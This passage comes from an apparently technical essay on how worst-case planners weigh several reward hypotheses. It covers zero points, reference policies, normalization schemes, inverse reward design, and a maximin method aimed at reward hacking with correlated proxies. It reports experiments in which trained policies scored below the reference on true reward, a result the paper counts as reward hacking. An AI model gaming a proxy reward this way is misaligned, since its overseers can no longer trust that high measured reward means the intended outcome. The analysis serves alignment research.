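If the set contains a reward function and its negative, both measured from the reference, the reference is always a maximin policy. A policy that gains g under one gains −g under the other, so its worst case is never above zero, which is what the reference gets. The test gives the same result, because the equal average of the two rewards is zero everywhere and every policy, including the reference, is optimal for it. Without a reference point, the worse of the two returns would be −|J(π)|, and the agent would choose a policy whose return is as close to zero as possible, which might not be Wait.

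Such pairs are hard to exclude without assumptions about people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers an observer who sees how a person behaves but doesn't know how that person turns wishes into actions. It proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the person might follow a procedure that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. A set containing every compatible reward would therefore contain the negative of each one, and a robot that planned for the worst case over that set would never have a reason to leave its reference.

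Ambiguity about only part of the world is less of a problem, because the robot can still take the Detour when A and B are the only hypotheses. But the robot will avoid the surface even if crossing it might be very rewarding. *Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this limitation with a robot that avoids both lava and a giant pot of gold.

### Taking the worst case at every step

So far the robot has scored a plan by its lowest total return under any hypothesis. A planner can instead take the lowest reward that any hypothesis gives each state on the route, then add those rewards up. Suppose a route has two cells, staying put is worth 0 under every hypothesis, and there is no discounting.

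| | First cell | Second cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Other hypothesis | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Lowest at each step | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The route returns 2 under both hypotheses, so a planner that compares whole returns takes it. A per-step planner scores the route at −2 and stays put, because the minimizer can pick a different reward at each step. *Inverse Reward Design* describes the per-step version as more conservative for this reason, although that version did better in the paper's small trial.

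The per-step planner in effect uses a larger hypothesis set, which contains every reward function that takes its value in each cell from one of the two original hypotheses. With 20 cells, there are 2²⁰ such functions, or just over a million. Adding averages of the original hypotheses would not lower the route's worst-case return, because every average gives the route a return of 2. But the larger set also includes the reward function that is −1 in both cells, which gives the route a return of −2.

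Of these million rewards, only the one made of the lowest value in every cell matters for the plan. It is never above any of the others, so it is the worst case for every policy. Per-step planning is therefore ordinary planning under a single, very pessimistic reward. This is convenient because the best action in a state doesn't depend on where the robot started, and the robot never needs to randomize. But with known transition probabilities and a finite hypothesis set, the linear program already handles whole returns, so convenience alone is a weak reason to enlarge the set.

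A better reason would be that the robot's uncertainty really is independent from cell to cell, so that learning that the user minds damage in one cell gives no information about the next. The extra combinations would then be real possibilities, whereas most of them are ruled out if the user minds noise either everywhere or nowhere. Uncertain transition probabilities can also be treated as independent or linked across states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) evaluated one policy both ways. At the three levels of uncertainty it tested, the worst-case return was 45.75, 37.37 and 31.51 with independent states, and 50.26, 41.74 and 35.63 with linked ones.

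Per-step minima also depend on how each hypothesis spreads its reward along the route. Potential-based shaping can move 2 units of reward from the second cell to the first under the first hypothesis, and 2 units the other way under the second hypothesis, so that both hypotheses give 1 to each cell. If the potential is zero at the start and end of the route, the route's return is still 2 and staying put is still worth 0, but the sum of the per-step minima rises from −2 to 2. Moving 100 units from the first cell to the second under the first hypothesis alone would instead lower that sum to −102.

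## What should each reward hypothesis be measured against?

Whether hypothesis C stopped the robot depended on C's zero point, so a designer needs a rule for choosing it. The usual rule is to pick a reference point and count every return as a gain or loss relative to it. *Inverse Reward Design* tried three reference points in the same planner, for a robot whose designer had forgotten one kind of danger.

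### A written reward as evidence

In the paper's story, an engineer called Alice has certain kinds of terrain in mind when she writes a reward function for a robot. Her function is a proxy for what she wants. It produces good behaviour on the terrain she considered, but the value it gives to any other terrain is accidental. The robot therefore treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, and works out which true rewards would have made Alice likely to write it.

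A trajectory ξ has a list of feature counts φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass. A reward hypothesis is a list of weights w, and it gives the trajectory a return of wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of each weight times its feature count. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows the proxy w̃ in the training environment. The paper assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃),

so Alice tends to write proxies that lead to a high true return in training, and a larger β means that she makes fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

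P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. The robot draws a set of samples w₁, w₂, … from this posterior and plans for the worst of them.

If the training map contains no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy. The weight on lava then has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), so the robot learns nothing about that weight from Alice's proxy. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. Lava will have a large negative weight in some samples, and a robot that plans for the worst sample will avoid it.

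The experiments used Lavaland, a grid of cells with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper measured how often the worst-case robot stepped on lava, compared with a robot that took the proxy literally. In the easier version, each terrain had its own feature. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per cell, and Alice fitted her proxy to 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knew, with rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In both versions, the worst-case robot avoided lava much better than the literal one. All the methods did worse when Alice trained a classifier on the known terrains and attached her rewards to its output, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

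The robot avoids pleasant surprises for the same reason. The pot of gold, like the lava, was absent from training, so its weight is just as uncertain. The paper acknowledges this and says the main remedy will probably be asking the designer follow-up questions, but that isn't available to a robot that can't ask.

### The posterior has no zero point

Adding a fixed vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every training trajectory doesn't change the robot's beliefs. It multiplies both the numerator of the posterior formula and every term in Z(w) by exp(β wᵀφ₀), so the factor cancels.

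A worst-case planner's plan may change when the designer encodes the features differently, even if the difference looks harmless. Adding a constant vector φ₀ to every trajectory's feature totals in the test environment adds wᵀφ₀ to every return under w. This amount depends on w, so each reward hypothesis can shift by a different amount.

In the two-action example from the paper's appendix, the robot picks the action valued at zero unless every sample prefers the other. The designer's encoding determines which action has value zero. If actions a₁ and a₂ have feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂, subtracting φ₂ from both feature vectors sets a₂'s value to zero, while subtracting φ₁ sets a₁'s value to zero.

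### Three reference points

The appendix proposes subtracting an offset cᵢ from the return under each sample wᵢ, and considers three choices.

| Reference point | Offset cᵢ | Behaviour the robot falls back on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | wᵢᵀφ(s₀) for each step | Staying where it is |
| Training feature counts | wᵢᵀφ̃ | Matching the features of its training behaviour |
| Log normalizer | log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ | Trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every sample |

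When the baseline is the training feature counts φ̃, a trajectory ξ scores wᵢᵀ(φ(ξ) − φ̃) under reward sample wᵢ. This score is zero under every sample if the trajectory's feature counts match those from training, so the robot can guarantee zero by doing what it did in training, provided the new map allows it. When the baseline is the initial state, the robot can guarantee zero by staying put.

The log normalizer doesn't pick out one behaviour. Imagine an agent that chooses trajectories at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their returns. A trajectory's return minus the log normalizer is then the logarithm of its probability. If the delivery robot's three plans are the only trajectories, the offset is

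log(e⁰ + e⁴ + e¹⁰) ≈ 10.0 under A and log(e⁰ + e⁴ + e⁻²⁰) ≈ 4.0 under B.

These are close to the best returns under A and B, so the robot is roughly minimizing its largest shortfall from the best plan, as minimax regret does. If it can randomize, it takes the Shortcut about 20% of the time.

This offset depends on how finely the designer divides up the options. If the designer counts 1,000 slightly different versions of the Detour as separate trajectories, the offset rises by almost 7 under B but only by about 1.2 under A. The robot then takes the Shortcut about 1% of the time, even though it has no new route and nobody has learned anything about the surface.

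In a small comparison before the main experiment, training feature counts gave the best results. The paper's explanation is that the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a route like those it knew. The terrain mix supports this, since the test maps were 95% familiar terrain, with dirt and grass still in a 70 to 30 ratio. On a map that was mostly lava, no route could match the training features. The paper expects the best reference to depend on the situation.

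Taking the minimum at each step, instead of over the whole trajectory, made a bigger difference than the choice of reference. The paper attributes this to the robot's limited number of samples. Per-step minima work if each dangerous terrain has a low weight in at least one sample, while whole-trajectory minima need a single sample that captures the worst case for all of them. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar terrains and each sample has an even chance of penalizing each one. Then 100 samples will almost certainly include a penalty for every terrain, but the chance that any one sample penalizes all ten is about 9%. If this explanation is correct, the result is a reason to draw more samples, but a weak reason to prefer per-step minima in general.

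### Absolute returns or gains over an expert

An expert's behaviour is another natural reference. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) instead use it to determine which reward functions to consider. They plan for the worst case over all reward functions under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible. In their example, ε is 25, and two reward functions, w₁ and w₂, fit the expert's behaviour.

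| Policy | Return under w₁ | Return under w₂ | Worst return | Worst gain over expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Alternative | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |

The alternative policy has the better worst case in absolute reward, 90 compared with 70 for the expert's policy. But if policies are judged by their worst case relative to the expert, the expert's policy is better, because the alternative earns 10 less than the expert under w₁. Huang and colleagues say that apprenticeship learning, which tries to do at least as well as an expert whose reward is unknown, would return the expert's policy. They prefer the alternative for its better guarantee.

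The guarantee of 90 is meaningful only if a return of 90 is equally good under w₁ and w₂. Measuring against the expert lowers w₁'s returns by 30 more than w₂'s. If we make this difference some smaller amount d, an agent that can randomize takes the alternative with probability (30 − d)/30, and an agent that can't switches to the expert's policy once d exceeds 20. The expert's behaviour gives no information about d, because whether a reward function fits that behaviour depends only on differences between returns under that function.

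Huang and colleagues mention another test of fit, in which the expert must achieve at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best return. With this test, the choice of zero point can change which hypotheses enter the set. Under w₂ the expert earns 70 out of a possible 90, or 78%, so a threshold of 80% would exclude w₂. Adding 100 to every return under w₂ makes this 170 out of 190, or 89%, so w₂ would be included. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) similarly warns economists about percentage changes in welfare, and compares the arbitrary zero of a utility scale to the zeros of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

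*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes an experiment in which the two kinds of measurement led to different behaviour from the same posterior. The planner maximizes the average, over the worst 5% of the posterior, of either the return J_r(π) or the gain J_r(π) − J_r(π_E), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. This rule is milder than maximin. The experiment used a small grid of red and white cells with unknown costs, and a demonstration that stayed on white. With 2,000 posterior samples, the planner took a shortcut through a red cell when it used the return, and avoided red completely when it used the gain.

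Some made-up costs show how this can happen. Suppose the demonstrator crossed five white cells. The agent starts somewhere else and can either cross five white cells or take a shortcut over one red cell and two white ones.

| Route | White −1, red −10 | White −10, red −11 | Worst return | Worst gain over demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five white cells | −5 | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Shortcut | −12 | −31 | −31 | −7 |

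The absolute planner plans for the hypothesis under which every cell has a high penalty, so it keeps its route short. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels the penalty for white cells, so the relative planner's route depends on the possible high penalty for red cells. The relative planner is more cautious here because the demonstrator was cautious. Brown and colleagues recommend comparing with a baseline when a good one is available, so the designer has to judge whether the baseline is good.

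Policymakers face the same choice when the data leave the effect of a programme uncertain. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for deciding, for example, who should receive job training. Suppose that a group's average outcome could be anywhere from 3 to 9 with training and from 2 to 6 without it, and that any combination is possible. Maximizing the worst outcome means training the group, because 3 is more than 2. Maximizing the worst improvement over no training means not training the group, because training could lower the outcome from 6 to 3.

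Jin and colleagues allow any policy as the baseline. If the government already trains everyone, the improvement rule keeps the training, because stopping it might lower the outcome from 9 to 2. When the evidence is this uncertain, the rule can preserve either status quo. Using absolute outcomes avoids that problem, and is easier to defend here than in the robot example because earnings with and without training are in the same currency.

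### Anchor policies

Economists who infer people's payoffs from their choices also need a reference. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual methods in a common form. The analyst chooses an anchor policy μ and an anchor function g, and requires that

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) in every state s.

This condition selects one reward function from all those that explain an expert's behaviour equally well. If μ always takes the same action and g is zero, that action has zero reward in every state. John Rust used such a condition in his 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine, and other models set the reward for doing nothing or for an outside option to zero. If μ picks every action equally often and g is zero, the rewards for the actions in each state add up to zero. In medicine, μ can be standard care and g the average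 outcome in past records.

For a worst-case planner, an anchor policy is a reference point. The reward functions that explain the expert equally well in this model differ by potential-based shaping, so anchoring a hypothesis means choosing its potential Φ. The shaped reward meets the condition when

Φ(s) = Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) − g(s) + γ E_μ[Φ(s′)],

where the last term averages over the next state under μ. This is the standard equation for the total of r − g that an agent collects by following μ from s. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every return, so the return of π becomes

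J_r(π) − J_r(μ) + J_g(μ),

where J_g(μ) is the total of g along the anchor policy. That last term is the same for every hypothesis, so it can't change the maximin choice. If all the hypotheses share the same g, the planner maximizes its worst gain over μ, whatever g is.

All this assumes that the environment stays the same. If it changes, the potential no longer cancels along the trajectory, and the choice of anchor can change which policy is best even under a single hypothesis. In a farming example from *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), if the analyst sets the payoff of planting soybeans to zero, the payoff of planting corn includes corn's effect on next year's soybeans as well as its current advantage.

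Suppose that both crops earn the same this year, that soybeans earn 10 more if they follow corn, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The analyst assigns corn a payoff of 9 and correctly predicts what the farmer plants. Now suppose the farmer moves to a new field every year, so that this year's crop has no effect on next year's. Corn then has no advantage, but the analyst's model still assigns it a payoff of 9.

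*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed an arbitrary zero to be harmless for predicting the effect of adding a known amount to a firm's profits. The choice of zero matters more for a robot that learned in one building and works in another. If its designer anchors the reward by giving Wait a reward of zero in every state, that assumption has to be true, or nearly true, of what people want.

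The estimate for the anchor also has to be accurate. Hao and colleagues tested their method on simulated sepsis patients, with no treatment as the anchor action. The method compares every action with no treatment, so an error in the anchor's estimate affects every reward. Two versions of their estimator had similar errors overall, but the version with a mean squared error of 489.2 for no treatment had an error of 18.62 in its rewards, compared with 4.76 for the version with a mean squared error of 121.8.

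In worst-case planning, an error like this can keep the robot from acting. If the delivery robot measures its plans against Wait and overestimates Wait's return under A by 15, the gains of the other plans under A are 15 too low, at −11 for the Detour and −5 for the Shortcut. With only A and B in the set, the robot then chooses Wait, although the Detour is better than Wait under both. So a designer should prefer a reference whose return is easy to estimate under every hypothesis.

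### The reference becomes the default

Measuring returns against a reference point removes the effect of shifts if the reference's return is estimated accurately. Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis changes the reference's return by the same amount, so every gain over the reference stays the same. The reference point does not set the scales, so how widely each hypothesis's returns should vary must be decided separately.

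But someone still has to choose the reference, and that choice can determine the plan. Here are the worst gains when the set contains A, B and C, where C is the hypothesis that all movement does slight harm.

| Reference | Worst gain of Wait | Worst gain of Detour | Worst gain of Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −1 | −20 |
| Detour | −4 | 0 | −24 |
| Shortcut | −10 | −6 | 0 |

Each plan wins when it is used as the reference, even if the robot can randomize. This follows from the freeze test, because Wait is the best plan under C, the Detour is best under the equal average of A and B, and the Shortcut is best under A. Adding hypotheses can let more policies pass that test but never makes a passing policy fail, so the robot's behaviour depends more on the reference as its uncertainty about the reward grows.

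This works well when the reference is safe. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built on inverse reward design and found that cautious planners tended to stay near their starting cell while still unsure of the reward. One planner scored each cell by its lowest reward among 100 samples, and another subtracted a large penalty for variance. Liampas calls this tendency "blindness to success" and warns that a large enough variance penalty might lead a planner to choose a harmful action because that action's reward is certain.

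A reference point can create that kind of certainty artificially, because the reference scores zero under every hypothesis, even one under which it is disastrous. Suppose we add D, the hypothesis that the package contains urgently needed medicine, and measure everything against Wait. The robot still Waits because of C, no matter how much moving would gain under D.

The other references have the same weakness. Matching the training features is safe if what was harmless in training is harmless now, and copying an expert is safe if the expert was careful and faced similar conditions. In each case the designer needs to know that one particular behaviour is acceptable under the true reward, and the hypothesis set doesn't contain that information. Waiting is probably acceptable for a delivery robot in an empty corridor. A car in the fast lane of a motorway needs a different default, such as pulling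 over, and its designer has to check that the car can always do that.

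## How can reward hypotheses be put on a common scale?

Measuring every return against Wait does not determine the scale of each hypothesis. To set the scales, a designer has to pick a quantity and treat it as the same size under every hypothesis. Here are four candidates.

| Rule | Normalized return of π | Assumed equal under every hypothesis | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight length | wᵀφ(π) / ‖w‖ | Overall size of the weights | Units of the features |
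| Best return | J(π) / \|J(best policy)\| | Value of the best policy, measured from zero | Zero point and best option |
| Range | (J(π) − min J) / (max J − min J) | Gap between best and worst option | The most extreme options |
| Variance | (J(π) − mean J) / standard deviation of J | Spread of the options | How the designer counts options |

As written here, the range and variance rules also change the zero points, which matters to a worst-case planner.

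### Limiting the size of the weights

When returns have the form wᵀφ(π), the designer can require every weight vector w to have length 1. This assumes that a user who cares more about one feature cares less about the others.

A weight vector's length depends on the units of its features. Suppose the robot records minutes saved and square metres of surface cracked. The Detour saves 4 minutes, and the Shortcut saves 10 but cracks 10 square metres. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, −3) reproduce A and B. Suppose the designer adds a third feature, cups of coffee spilled, with a weight of −10 under A and 0 under B. None of the plans spills coffee, so the returns stay the same, but A's vector now has a length of about 10 and B's about 3.2. Dividing by these lengths gives the Detour a return of 0.4 under A and 1.3 under B, and a robot that can randomize takes the Shortcut about 11% of the time. If the designer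 records coffee in millilitres instead, at 250 to the cup, A's coffee weight becomes −0.04, its vector's length drops to about 1, and the robot always takes the Detour.

Setting an upper limit on the length, instead of an exact value, doesn't fix the scale. The set then contains every shrunken copy of each reward, and also each reward's negative unless the designer restricts the signs of the weights. As a result, the reference is always a maximin policy.

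### Dividing by the best return

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines reward functions learned from several experts. The vector of weights on these functions has length at most 1, but the functions can be any size. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and each answer is used to update a probability distribution over the weights. If one reward function takes huge values, a single answer could rule out a large share of the possible weights. To prevent this, Peschl and colleagues divide each learned reward by the absolute return of the policy that imitates the corresponding expert. They estimate this return by averaging, and the imitation policy need not be optimal.

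A rough scale is good enough for that purpose, because the person's answers can correct the weights. In one test, an agent on a small grid had to choose between using a fire extinguisher and escorting six lost people. After 10 answers it consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it closely matched the preferences about both goals. A robot that can't ask questions would have to use whatever scale the division produced.

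The best returns under A and B are 10 and 4. Dividing each return by the best one under the same hypothesis gives the Detour 0.4 under A and 1 under B, and the Shortcut 1 under A and −5 under B. A robot that can randomize then maximizes its worst-case scaled return by taking the Shortcut one time in eleven. This rule assumes that the best attainable result is equally good whether the surface is harmless or fragile, and nothing in the example supports that assumption.

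Under C, the hypothesis that all movement does slight harm, the best plan is Wait, with a return of 0, so the rule would divide by zero. Adding a constant to every return under C avoids this, but the scale then depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. The Detour's normalized return is −99 if we add 0.01 and 0.8 if we add 5. The same problem arises under B if the Detour is blocked.

### Mapping each hypothesis to the range 0 to 1

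Range normalization rescales each reward hypothesis so that its worst option gets 0 and its best option gets 1. It divides by zero only if a hypothesis gives every option the same reward, in which case the designer can ignore that hypothesis's scale.

| Policy | A | B | C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three plans tie with a worst-case score of 0. Under C, moving was only 1 worse than waiting before rescaling, but it is the worst plan available, so the rule stretches that difference across the whole scale and gives moving a 0. Waiting also gets a 0, because it is the worst plan under A.

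Suppose the robot also has a fourth option that nobody would choose, such as driving down a flight of stairs, with returns of −90 under A, −20 under B and −99 under C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Detour | 0.94 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Stairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Detour wins with 0.94. The robot has learned nothing about the user and won't use the stairs, but including them as an option makes C's penalty for movement relatively small, which breaks the tie. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalization that leads to efficient outcomes depends on irrelevant options unless one utility function alone determines the result.

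Randomizing makes the first case worse. Without the stairs, the best mixture is 48% Wait, 8% Detour and 44% Shortcut, and its normalized guarantee is 0.48. On B's original scale, that mixture returns about −8.6, far less than waiting does. The normalization replaces the common reference point, Wait, with a different zero for each hypothesis.

A designer can keep Wait at zero and use the range only to set the scale. As before, the robot then waits whenever C is in the set, with or without the stairs. When the set contains only A and B, adding the stairs still changes the robot's choice. The stairs increase A's range from 10 to 100 and leave B's at 24, so a robot that can randomize goes from always taking the Detour to taking the Shortcut about 12% of the time.

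### Equalizing the variance

Philosophers face the same problem in asking how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord look for a scale that gives equally probable theories equal influence. They reject Ted Lockhart's proposal, range normalization, which gives every theory's values the same range. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99% to a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalization makes a lie under the first theory as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the second. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%. The absolutist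 theory puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, and range normalization doesn't depend on where options lie between the ends.

They propose equalizing the variance instead. Their first argument treats the returns under a hypothesis as a point in space, with one axis for each option. Hypotheses that are indifferent between all options lie on the diagonal, and have no influence on the choice. The shortest distance from a hypothesis to the diagonal is

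√[(J(π₁) − m)² + … + (J(πₙ) − m)²],

where m is the mean return of the n options. For a fixed number of options this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. The result depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the largest difference on any axis, the same argument supports equal ranges, and if it is the sum of the differences, it supports equal average deviations from the median.

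Their second argument is about voting power. When one is completely uncertain about the theories, a tiny increase in any theory's probability should improve the expected decision by the same amount, measured by that theory's values. They prove that only variance normalization meets this condition when it also supplies the units for measuring the improvement. If one counts only how often the extra probability changes the decision, the rule that meets the condition is instead the one that equalizes the average difference in value between two options.

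Both arguments are about averaging, where adding a constant to all returns under one hypothesis doesn't change which plan is best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention that one could set every mean to zero for convenience, which gives the formula in the first table. In worst-case planning, setting the means to zero can change which plan is best, because it makes the average option the reference point under each hypothesis. If the three plans are weighted equally, their worst normalized returns under A, B and C are −1.14 for Wait, −0.71 for the Detour and −1.40 for the Shortcut, so a robot that must pick one plan takes the Detour.

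A robot that can randomize picks each plan a third of the time. That mixture returns zero under every hypothesis, and the freeze test shows that nothing can do better. If we weight the original returns by 16% for A, 4% for B and 80% for C, all three plans tie at zero, so under that average choosing at random is as good as anything else. The robot has frozen, but it still drives over a possibly fragile surface one time in three. If we instead use Wait as the zero point and the standard deviation only for scaling, the robot waits when C is in the set and takes the Detour when it isn't.

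Like the log normalizer, the variance depends on how one counts the options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight the options by the decision-maker's prior probabilities, so the scale doesn't change as the decision-maker learns. They also prefer to normalize across all the decisions the decision-maker might face. Normalizing within each decision can lead to a cycle, with X chosen over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. It also makes every decision equally important under every theory, although a lie may matter a lot to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian.

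Normalizing across decisions could keep a little noise from becoming a veto under C, provided that much more is at stake under C in other decisions. If, under C, the user is mildly bothered by movement and cares about little else, normalizing still makes that mild objection as large as the objections under other hypotheses. Giving moral theories equal influence may be fair, though the three philosophers disagree about whether it has any bearing on how the theories really compare. But reward hypotheses are guesses about one user, who may not mind much.

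Another approach is to use something with the same value under every hypothesis. The Detour is worth 4 more than waiting under both A and B, which fixes B's scale relative to A's. But the result depends on the item chosen. For example, a population's value might be its average wellbeing under one moral theory and its total wellbeing under another. If the scales are set so that the two theories match for worlds with one person, the total theory determines nearly every real choice, because so many people exist, whereas matching them for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people makes the average theory determine nearly every real choice.

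### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply equal variance to an infinite hypothesis set. The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy. The set contains every reward function R that satisfies three conditions when the agent follows the reference policy:

- the mean of R is M,
- the standard deviation of R is V,
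- the correlation of R with the proxy is r.

These averages are taken over state-action pairs (a state and the action taken in it), weighted by how often the reference policy visits each pair. The first condition fixes the zero point, because the reference policy has the same return under every R. The second fixes the scale using the spread over the steps of one policy, whereas ordinary variance normalization uses the spread over the available policies.

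To see what the worst case is, let P be the proxy after rescaling it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set has the form

R = M + V[rP + √(1 − r²) Z],

where Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The opponent can choose only Z. Let L be how often the new policy π visits a pair divided by how often the reference visits it, and let E[P] be the average proxy reward under π. The part of L that neither a constant nor P can account for has size √(χ² − E[P]²), where χ² is the reference policy's average of L², minus 1. The worst Z points in exactly the opposite direction from that part, so it penalizes visits that the proxy doesn't explain. The worst-case return of π is therefore

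M + V[r E[P] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[P]²)].

Requiring every reward in the set to have the same M and the same V normalizes the rewards. Because the rewards share these values, M and V don't affect the choice of policy, just as switching from dollars to cents wouldn't. But if rewards that penalized the fragile surface had a larger V than the others, the calculation would no longer reduce to this formula, and the best policy could change.

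The baseline for comparison is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), from Laidlaw and colleagues. It maximizes the proxy return minus a penalty for visiting different state-action pairs from the reference. In the same units, it maximizes

E[P] − √(1 − r²) √χ².

When M is set to 0, both objectives are zero at the reference policy and positive for exactly the same policies, those whose proxy gain E[P] exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². This threshold is 95% of √χ² at r = 0.3 and 44% at r = 0.9. If no policy exceeds it, both methods should stay with the reference policy.

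### Places the reference policy has never been

All three conditions are averages over the reference policy's visits. A state-action pair that the reference never visits has no weight in these averages, so the opponent can make its reward arbitrarily low, and any policy that might reach the pair has no lower limit on its return. Rarely visited pairs are also a problem. If the reference visits a pair 0.1% of the time and the new policy visits it 10% of the time, that pair alone adds about 10 to χ².

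If the reference policy has never crossed the unfamiliar surface, the robot will therefore avoid it, however high the proxy reward for crossing. That is safe as long as some known route exists. If every available policy must enter unfamiliar territory, none of them has a lower limit, and the rule does not favor a gentle crossing over a reckless one. The proof that a policy's true gain over the reference is at least its worst-case gain also assumes that the policy avoids unvisited pairs.

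A second version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The limit then applies to the variance of the whole reward, so changing a feature's units has no effect, whereas it would matter if the limit applied to the length of the weight vector. But the calculation needs the reference policy's visits to cover every dimension of the feature space, which they don't if a feature such as lava is always zero in them.

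The software can only estimate L, using a neural network in the larger environments. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original network received too little training, and that ORPO still visited some pairs the reference had missed. More training reduced those visits. Their worst-case returns leave out trajectories that reach unseen pairs, where the method is most pessimistic, and they report the frequency of such pairs separately. In two environments the network detected no unseen pairs, though the researchers say the network may have failed.

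### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, with five training runs each. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy reward is based on vehicle speed and the true reward on commuting time. The table gives results for four of the environments, at the r they selected for each. Higher values are better, and the worst-case columns use M = 0 and V = 1.

| Environment | r | Reference, true | ORPO, true | Maximin, true | ORPO, worst | Maximin, worst |
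|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −51,300 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −292,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −255 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −9.2 | −1.4 |

In the fifth environment, a language model was trained on a small model's scores and evaluated on a much larger model's scores. True reward was 15.97 for the reference, 16.51 for ORPO, 16.32 for maximin and 16.12 for a method that combines several reward models.

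Maximin had much better worst cases than ORPO, but ORPO had a higher true reward in three of the five environments. Neither comparison is quite fair. The true-reward column for ORPO uses a setting chosen by looking at the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. The worst-case column uses penalties matched to r, which covered only a narrow band, and the paper says ORPO would need a wider search. The version of maximin given the features did better on true reward, with −675 in Traffic and −9.9 in Pandemic, but its worst-case advantage shrank when the evaluation used features missing from its training.

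Every worst-case return in the table is negative, while the reference policy scores zero by construction. So the trained policies are not maximin policies, and a robot that followed the reference policy would have a better guarantee. Even following the trained policy half the time and the reference otherwise would halve the loss, because E[P] and √χ² would both halve. Training probably didn't find the best policy for the objective, and in that case the bound on true gains gives no protection.

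The true rewards support this. Maximin was trained at nine values of r in each of the four environments in the table. In 23 of these 36 cases, its average true reward was below the reference's, which is the paper's definition of reward hacking. ORPO's was below the reference's in 21 cases. In Traffic, maximin had a higher average true reward than the reference only at r = 0.3 and 0.4.

The designer therefore needs a good value of r, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to choose one. They suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of steps that someone has labeled with their true rewards. A robot that cannot ask for true rewards during its task would need that sample before it starts.

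## Does minimizing regret solve the problem?

A reference policy such as Wait cancels shifts, but it also becomes the robot's default once the hypotheses disagree enough. Minimax regret cancels shifts differently, by comparing each policy with the best policy for the hypothesis in question. The regret of π under hypothesis i is

Rᵢ(π) = [max over π′ of Jᵢ(π′)] − Jᵢ(π),

and the planner chooses the policy whose largest regret across the hypothesis set is smallest. This is the same as maximin after setting the best return under every hypothesis to zero.

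If we multiply every return under hypothesis i by s > 0 and add c, the regret becomes

[s · max over π′ of Jᵢ(π′) + c] − [s · Jᵢ(π) + c] = s · Rᵢ(π).

The constant c cancels, so shifting a hypothesis, whether on purpose or through shaping, can't change the plan. The scale s remains.

| Policy | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
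| Detour | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 24 | 1 | 24 |

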